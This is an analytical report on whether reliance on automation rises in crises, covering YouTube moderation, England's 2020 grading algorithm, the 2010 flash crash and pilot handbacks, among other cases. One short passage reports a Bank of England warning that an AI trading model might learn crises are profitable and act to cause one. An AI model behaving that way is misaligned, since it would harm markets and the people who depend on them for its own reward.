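| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Share of removals first flagged by software | 93% | 95% |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Reliance on automation increased because software now often made the final decision on flagged videos, although its share of the flagging had hardly changed. Uploaders appealed against just under 3 per cent of removals in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals became more common, but most uploaders never appeal, so the true error rate is unknown.

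YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos, particularly those involving violent extremism or danger to children. The extra errors therefore do not show that the software coped badly with new conditions. YouTube also withheld the usual penalties for most videos removed without review, which reduced the harm to uploaders when a removal was mistaken.

Facebook faced the same shortage, but it depended on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury. With fewer reviewers, it acted on about 911,000 of these posts in the second quarter of 2020, down from 1.7 million in the first. An organisation that loses staff can do less of the work instead of automating it, which can also leave people unprotected.

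### Grading without exams

England's 2020 exam grades are the clearest example of a large rise in reliance. The government cancelled that summer's exams in March and told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual had long used statistics to set grade boundaries, but each student's grade had still depended on their own exam marks, which did not exist in 2020.

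Schools sent in a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual's algorithm largely set aside the predicted grades. It used the school's results in previous years, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams, to decide how many of each grade the school should receive. It then gave out those grades in rank order. An outstanding student at a school that had never had a top grade could therefore be denied one. Students in very small groups kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data for the statistical method.

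The results for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, came out on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades, about 280,000 in all. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, and by 2 points at state comprehensives. After four days of protests, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

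Ofqual had tested the method by using it to predict the 2019 results. Teachers hadn't ranked the 2019 students, so the test ranked them by their actual exam marks. In 2020 there would be no exam marks, only teachers' rankings, and the test couldn't show how well the method would work with those.

Ofqual could have used teachers' grades instead of the algorithm, and the government switched to them within days. The serious drawback of teachers' grades was inflation. About 25 per cent of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019. The algorithm would have raised that share to about 28 per cent, whereas the final grades raised it to about 38 per cent. Officials relied on the algorithm because they wanted to prevent that inflation and saw no other way to do so quickly for a whole country.

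### A score for a new disease

Hospitals had less time to choose. Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, had developed a score that uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate. It had built the score from the records of patients treated before the pandemic. In April 2020 the health news outlet STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the score for COVID-19 patients while many were still trying to find out whether it worked for those patients.

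Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked the score against 392 COVID-19 admissions. About a quarter of the patients deteriorated, meaning they died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. When one patient from this group was compared with one from the rest, both chosen at random, the patient who deteriorated had the higher score 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At a high threshold, the score flagged 14 per cent of patients, and 74 per cent of those deteriorated. But it flagged only 39 per cent of all the patients who deteriorated.

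The score was therefore reasonable for finding some patients who needed attention, but dangerous for ruling out the rest. Hospitals that adopted it early took a risk, because they could not have known either of these things. The risk turned out better than it might have, and a tired doctor with too many patients might have done worse than the score. The reports show that hospitals extended the score to a new disease, but not how much reliance rose, because they don't include counts of how many decisions doctors left to it before and after the outbreak.

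### Patriot missiles in 2003

In the Patriot case, reliance on automation was high, but there is no measurement showing that it rose under pressure. Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can identify a target and fire at it without human input. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

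Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 already made automatic engagement the default, because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. The Army had therefore decided how far to rely on the system before the fighting began. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target.

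That default made sense against missiles, but in 2003 it also exposed thousands of friendly flights to the same fast procedure. The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon in 2005, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and only nine engagements with ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of misidentification could kill someone.

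Stress can also lead crews to disregard a system that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air defence system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was a military aircraft descending. The Navy trained its crews to put human judgement first. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach removes the risk.

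### Chatbots in a mental health crisis

Individuals can also run out of alternatives. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Many could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered human connection essential in such a crisis, and they argue that chatbots should help people move towards it.

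This survey can show why people turn to chatbots in a crisis, but not how many do or whether they use them more than at other times, because it included only people who had already used one in a crisis. Better evidence of the scale comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. This figure counts people in distress who use ChatGPT, but does not show how much they rely on it or whom they would otherwise have asked.

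A study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot comes closer to measuring a change. Use peaked in the evening, when ordinary care is hardest to reach. This may be because people turn to a chatbot when nobody else is available, but they also have more free time in the evening.

Public tests of health AI contain few questions about self-harm or suicidal thoughts. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. It found 36 that involved self-harm and 73 that involved suicidal thoughts, together less than 0.7 per cent. Most of these came from posts on a medical forum. The newer benchmarks, which cover conversations and data from wearable devices, had at most 14.

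Most health questions have nothing to do with suicide, so a low share is not a fault in itself, but 14 cases are too few to show how reliable a chatbot is. Even if a chatbot handled all 14 well, its failure rate in similar conversations could be as high as about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that these benchmarks provide almost no evidence on whether chatbots perform worse in a crisis.

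Premise B is weaker here than it appears from the public benchmarks, because developers run larger tests of their own. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. By the company's own standard, 91 per cent of the answers were acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version, which people in crisis had already been using for about two months.

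## What did automated trading do in the flash crash of 2010?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is one of the few emergencies with a count of how many decisions organisations left to software, because exchanges record every trade. American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour that afternoon. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

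The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. They published their joint findings, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010.

A *future* is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The crash centred on the E-Mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. *Liquidity* is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. *Market makers* supply liquidity by offering both to buy and to sell, and they earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices.

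### From 2:32 to 2:45

The market was in trouble before the selling algorithm started. News about European government debt had unsettled investors, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it already owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. It could also have hired an intermediary or entered the orders by hand.

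High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in large volumes and hold very little at any moment, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs were also among the first, buying E-Minis while selling shares or index funds, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-Mini's price fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes.

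Then, for 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves. They traded more than 27,000, about half of the market's volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent. The remaining buy orders were for fewer than 1,050 contracts. At its average pace, the algorithm could have sold that many in less than half a minute.

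At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the rest, more than half of the total, while the price was recovering.

### How volume fed the selling

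The algorithm used trading volume to gauge how much selling the market could absorb. This is reasonable in ordinary trading, since a busy market usually has many willing buyers. On 6 May, however, much of the volume came from traders trying to get rid of contracts they had just bought. Each resale counted as new volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

A simple model shows how strong this loop could become. Let *a* be the number of contracts the algorithm sells in a minute, *B* the volume that has nothing to do with its sales, and *m* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, including the first sale. Then

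aₜ = 0.09 × (B + m × aₜ₋₁)

If *B* is 20,000 contracts a minute and every buyer keeps what they buy, so that *m* is 1, the algorithm's selling settles at about 2,000 contracts a minute. If each contract it sells changes hands six times, its selling settles at about 3,900. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, its selling keeps accelerating until it runs out of contracts or someone stops it.

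The feedback between the algorithm's selling and trading volume was limited. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used the CFTC's records of individual accounts, and their figures show that traders exchanged nearly 500,000 E-Minis between 2:32 and the halt. The algorithm sold 35,000 of these, or about 7 per cent. This was slightly below its target, as one would expect when volume was climbing and the algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume. Even so, it sold more than the overall net sales of long-term investors, who as a whole sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Without the algorithm, their buying and selling might have roughly balanced, although other investors would also have behaved differently in a calmer market.

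The algorithm's behavior is the best evidence from that day for premise C, that automation is more likely to fail in a crisis. The algorithm had no bug and followed its instructions exactly. Those instructions depended on a link between volume and liquidity that broke down under stress, which makes this a clear case of distribution shift.

### The same trader had done this before

In the 12 months before the crash, only two single-day sales of E-Minis had been as large or larger, and the same fund company had made one of them. The staff report compares its methods on the two occasions:

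| | Earlier sale | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what placed the orders | People, plus several algorithms | One algorithm |
| What set the pace | Price, time and volume | Volume alone |
| Time to sell 75,000 contracts | More than 5 hours | About 20 minutes |

The second sale was at least 15 times as fast. Comparing the two sales is the closest thing in the case to a measurement of premise A, because the same company sold the same amount both times but left a larger share of the decisions to software the second time. In the earlier sale, people entered some of the orders over the course of the day and could see how the market reacted. On 6 May, the company left all of the timing to a formula in a market already under stress.

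This comparison covers only two sales, and it doesn't establish that the company chose the algorithm *because* the market was stressed. The company might have made the same choice on a quiet morning. The comparison is also subject to *outcome selection*, which means judging a system only on cases picked because they turned out badly. No one would have examined these two sales so closely if the second had gone smoothly.

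The table also mixes two changes, since the company used both fewer people and a cruder algorithm. The second change may have mattered more, because an algorithm with a price limit would have slowed or stopped as the market fell, even with nobody watching it. MarketWatch quotes a CFTC official who called the timing of the trade "unfortunate", but bad timing would have done much less damage if the software had taken prices into account.

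### The systems that stopped

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45, when the E-Mini was close to its lowest point. Many firms that supplied liquidity in shares had set their trading systems to pause if prices moved too far. The systems paused at about the same time, and people at each firm then had to decide whether to resume trading.

The trading firms had good reasons to hesitate. The prices on their screens might have been wrong, and exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm with only one side of a deal. Some firms doubted that their systems could handle so many orders. A number of them told investigators that, because prices were falling across so many types of security at once, they feared a disaster they had not yet heard about and their strategies were not designed to handle.

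Some firms widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, some offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of their securities. People who take over from automated systems in other fields face the same difficulty.

Over 98 per cent of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at least 60 per cent away from that price, some at a penny and some at $100,000. These prices were *stub quotes*, placeholders that market makers posted far from the market price because the rules required them to quote even when they did not want to trade. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled these trades that evening.

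The firms' reliance on their software fell abruptly when the crisis came, which is the opposite of premise A. The episode supports premise B, since people who knew the strategies well doubted that they would work in such conditions. It provides little evidence about premise C, because a strategy that isn't running can't make a bad trade. The harm came from firms withdrawing from the market. Each pause was sensible for the firm that had set it, and a single firm stopping would have barely affected the market. But similar price moves triggered many pauses at once, so the result resembled a *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a design, a supplier or a trigger.

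Many of the cancelled trades involved ordinary investors, some of whom had left *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level. These orders do nothing on a calm day but trigger sales in a crash without any further human decision, so reliance on them rises in a crisis by design. They are a very simple form of automation, and they fit premise A better than the high-speed systems do. They also depend on someone being willing to buy at a price close to the last one, which is usually the case.

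### The dispute over causes

In a June 2010 survey cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the crash.

The account records support a narrower criticism. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, over the three days before the crash, then checked whether the pattern changed as the price fell on 6 May.

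The high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale, and their share of trading fell from 34 to 29 per cent, although total volume more than doubled. The market makers' pattern did change. In an earlier presentation of the work, Kirilenko and colleagues reported that the market makers were caught on the wrong side of the fall and that about half of them withdrew during the recovery. They also concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

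Even if the finding is right, high-frequency traders may have made the crash worse. Kirilenko and colleagues note that these traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts just before the halt, as the price fell further, while the market makers held on to theirs. A strategy of never holding much is harmless when there are plenty of other buyers, but it adds to the selling at the worst time if it doesn't change once those buyers have gone. The result for premise A is still fairly clear. The market did not come to depend more on high-frequency traders as the crisis grew, and their share of volume fell.

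A crash of this kind can happen without any machine malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a theory in which market makers keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances, because standing ready for large ones all day is expensive. In that theory, a sudden excess of selling overwhelms them, and buyers appear only after the price drops steeply. On 6 May, high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Other traders bought most of the excess, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to offset their purchases.

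CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, maintained that its markets had functioned properly and pointed out that it had cancelled no trades. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Nanex, a market data company, argued that the large seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's trades and found that about half were market orders, which do execute immediately. The staff report and the study by Kirilenko and colleagues agree on much of what happened, but they are not independent, because the report drew on an early version of the study.

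In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in London. On the day of the crash he had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called *spoofing*, makes a market look weaker than it is. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. His orders may well have added to the pressure, but he had been placing them for more than two hours by then, so they don't explain why the price collapsed when it did.

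### Halts, and what went wrong with them

The five-second halt impressed regulators. During it, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and an auction then set the price at which trading resumed. In a presentation, Kirilenko and colleagues still listed how the halt had worked as an open question. It might have given people time to think, or only interrupted the algorithms' timing. Five seconds is not long for a person to reassess a market, so the second explanation deserves more attention than it usually gets. That explanation also matters for anyone who sees trading halts as a model for AI agents.

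Market-wide trading halts already existed, but they required a fall of 10 per cent, and the Dow fell by only about 9. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* describes how regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent. The new rule was first used in March 2020, when it stopped trading on four days.

In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The rule paused trading only after a bad trade had occurred, and Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* notes that a mistaken trade could trigger a pause.

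*Price bands* replaced these halts from April 2013. They prevent trades more than a set distance from a share's recent price, generally 5 per cent for heavily traded shares and 10 per cent for others. If trading can't resume inside the band within 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the bands permanent. It cites analyses which found that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the earlier halts. The analyses also found that when a price reached the edge of its band, the episode ended within five seconds more than 90 per cent of the time. Another analysis found more pauses and more cancelled trades among less heavily traded securities. The SEC thought this might be due to inaccurate starting prices, which a later amendment corrected.

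The bands were tested most severely on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy triggered a worldwide sell-off. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of nearly four each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

The safeguards interfered with one another. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that nearly half of the shares these funds held did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange because of other protections against a crash. Without those prices, traders could not easily work out what the funds were worth. The funds' prices plunged, which set off the halts. Late openings in New York can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index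 of shares listed on another exchange, also swung wildly.

Reopening could also lead to more pauses. If a fund resumed trading at a poor price, the new band formed around that price, and a return to a sensible one could trigger another pause. In November 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that trading could resume only after an auction on the security's main exchange. The auction's price range widened gradually if more time was needed.

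These safeguards are also automated, and they fit the three premises better than most of the trading algorithms do. Traders depend on them almost exclusively in crises, ordinary days provide little evidence of how they will work in a crisis, and they worked badly in 2015. The exchanges told the SEC that the revised bands had worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018, but that nothing like 24 August 2015 had happened since the change.

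The same order shows why testing in advance is difficult. The exchanges wanted to stop doubling the width of the bands in the first 15 minutes of the day, when mistaken trades were most common. In past trading, the narrower bands would have roughly quadrupled the number of times shares reached their limits. The exchanges expected a much smaller increase because they thought traders would adjust their quotes to the new bands. The SEC accepted that nobody could practically measure this adjustment before the rule took effect, and asked for an analysis afterwards.

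### Stress tests for trading algorithms

The European Commission also regulates the algorithms themselves. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to test every year that their trading systems can withstand heavier order flows or market stress. One required test runs the system at twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received during the previous six months. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. The version in the rulebook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, also requires firms to set out their testing methods before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm.

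Testing at double a recent peak may not be enough. If a firm's busiest moment in the past six months was three times its normal level, it will test at six times normal, which is still below the nearly tenfold rise of 6 May. A quiet half-year lowers the peak, so the test is weakest after a long calm, when people are also most likely to have forgotten what a crisis is like.

A volume test also checks only whether a system keeps running. The algorithm of 6 May did, so it would presumably have passed. The regulation goes further and requires firms' testing methods to ensure that an algorithm doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed conditions. But firms design the tests themselves and must run them away from the live market. A firm can replay the prices of 6 May to its algorithm, but those prices won't respond to what the algorithm sells, and that response was central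 to the problem.

### AI traders

Liquidity still disappears under stress. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* measured orders close to the market price in the same E-Mini contract in spring 2025, when American tariffs unsettled markets. Their volume collapsed over about two weeks, while liquidity in American shares fell more modestly. The trading halts and price bands of the previous fifteen years limited how prices could move when market makers withdrew, but gave them no incentive to keep trading.

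Central banks now worry that AI could make such withdrawals more uniform. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms using advanced AI to trade could take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also warned that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make one more likely. These are warnings about possible risks, not findings from a past crisis.

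An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists gives some reason for optimism. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. Each player received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what previous players had done. The models relied more on their own clues than the professionals had and followed the crowd less, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to follow it.

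That is encouraging about panics that spread by imitation, but the liquidity providers of 2010 didn't need to copy one another. Their systems paused together because they applied similar rules to the same falling prices. A thousand copies of one language model could likewise ignore every other trader and still sell at the same moment, if they all read the same news and drew the same conclusion. The game also had no flood of orders and no buyers leaving the market. A better test would put many copies of a model into a simulated market, let their sales move the price, and then remove most of the other buyers.

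## What happens when automation hands the hardest moments back to people?

The trading firms whose systems paused on 6 May 2010 knew that their software had stopped and roughly why, because they had set its limits themselves. People who take over from automation often know much less. A *handback* occurs when an automated system returns control to a person, often because it has reached its limits. If Bainbridge is right, handbacks will go badly, because they come when the task is hardest and the person is out of practice. Accidents, experiments and a blackout in San Francisco partly support this.

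### Automation surprise

Operators can misunderstand what a system is doing long before it needs their help. *Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) examines the surprises that result. They usually start with a small misunderstanding about what the system is set up to do, which then grows unnoticed. Operators often discover it from the odd behaviour of the aircraft or plant rather than from the system's displays.

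Sarter and colleagues argue that surprises are most likely when a system acts without a new instruction, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. A flight computer meets the first condition when it changes mode by itself on reaching a set altitude. A crisis tends to worsen the other two, because it calls for modes that operators seldom use and leaves them less time to study a display.

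An Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people, is a standard example. Pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the autopilot's mode. French investigators could not be certain what happened, but one likely explanation is that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in rate mode. The plane would then have descended at 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast as they intended. The autopilot never returned control to the crew, who apparently saw no reason to take over.

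### Air France 447

When automation hands control back, the crew at least knows that something has changed. On 1 June 2009, that was not enough to save Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its final report.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the *pitot probes*, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot could not fly without a reliable speed, so it disconnected at 2:10:05. The system that controls engine thrust disconnected soon after.

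The loss of reliable speed readings also changed the *control law*, the rules the aircraft's computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The computers switched to alternate law, which lacks stall protection and made the aircraft respond more sharply when the pilot tried to level the wings.

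The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. At 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and he kept pulling back for most of that time. The speed readings had recovered within about a minute of the first fault, but by then the aircraft was stalling. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The crew never formally identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

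Some of the remaining automation made the crew's task harder. The stall warning relied on sensor readings that the computers rejected when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, also disappeared and reappeared several times, and at some moments it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

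The original fault was brief, and the crew only needed to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the airspeed readings returned. But neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

Other crews coped with the same handback. The BEA studied 13 earlier incidents in which similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Apart from a few deliberate descents, the crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. Flight 447 draws attention because it crashed, so it can't show on its own how crews usually handle a handback. The 13 incidents suggest that most crews manage the loss of speed readings, though they are too few to show how often it ends in disaster.

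The crew of Flight 447 had relied on the autopilot in the hours before it disconnected, and their training had assumed that it would keep working at that altitude. The accident is therefore a case of automation handing control back at a hard moment, rather than of reliance peaking in the conditions where automation was least tested.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because software called MCAS kept pushing their noses down. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had added it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled in such conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

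On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly countered it before the crew lost control. All 189 people on board died. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and flew on to their destination.

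Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed that a crew would recognise the effects of a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. A 2020 investigation by the US House transport committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

By the time of the second crash, which killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019, pilots had heard of MCAS. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

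Flight 447 and the MAX accidents seem to call for opposite remedies. Software that disconnected when its sensors disagreed would probably have prevented the MAX crashes, and Boeing's revised version does compare the two sensors. But the autopilot on flight 447 did disconnect. A designer who decides whether automation stays engaged or disconnects also decides what the crew must do, and in both cases the crew got a task they had not practised and could not easily identify.

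### Are pilots out of practice?

Pilots practise emergencies, but they usually know which one is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator on three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced them both as practised in training and without warning. The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly.

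The pilots evidently knew what to do, since they had just done it or were about to, but they lacked practice in recognising the event and choosing a response. This extends premise B to people, because airlines test the pilots who serve as their fallback in conditions that differ from a real emergency in the most important way.

A second simulator study qualifies Bainbridge's claim that manual skill decays. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying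 tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

Both studies are small, and pilots in a simulator know somebody is watching. Still, the findings agree with each other and with what happened on flight 447, where the co-pilot's worst problem was that he did not understand what the aircraft was doing. More hours of flying by hand on clear days might not have helped him much.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

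If people lose track of a task when a machine does it, then the more of the task the machine does, the worse off they should be when it fails. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The *degree of automation*, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over, is low for an alarm that only reports a fault and high for a system that diagnoses the fault, picks a remedy and carries it out.

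Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less work in normal operation, but they knew less about what was going on and performed worse when the automation failed. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

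In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One group worked by hand. A second had an aid that diagnosed faults, a third had one that also recommended repairs, and a fourth had one that also carried out the repairs once the student agreed.

The students with aids used them for three 40-minute sessions and then worked by hand again. Those who had used the two simpler aids kept the oxygen level in range better than in their first manual session, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse. That decline was the only clear sign that the aids had hurt performance, since no group became less accurate at diagnosing faults. Two hours is too short for a skill to fade, so we can learn little from the experiment about operators who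 have watched a machine for years.

At the end of the third assisted session, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had told them to check every one. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. The most automated aid did not mislead people more often than the others. Of the 18 students who were misled, 11 had opened every reading they needed to spot the error, but too briefly to take it in, so a rule requiring checks would not have caught most of these mistakes.

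The lumberjack effect may be weaker among professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with trained operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Professional operators know their plant well, work in teams and have many sources of information besides the automation, any of which could protect them.

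Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the kind of automation the study used, its measure of what operators knew about the situation, and its lack of any measure of routine performance. They also thought the study might have had too few participants to detect the effect, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support. They were defending their own meta-analysis, but their point about sample size is fair. The trade-off is well supported for simplified laboratory tasks but remains unproven for experienced crews in complex plants. A designer should not assume that less automation would make such a crew safer.

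### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, but it can send a request to a remote worker when its software has low confidence about what to do. One group of workers serves many cars, so this arrangement works only if the cars don't all need help at once.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation helped black out nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights in the affected area went dark. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for their answer.

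The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments as well. The two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car in the way of other crews |
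| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
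| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

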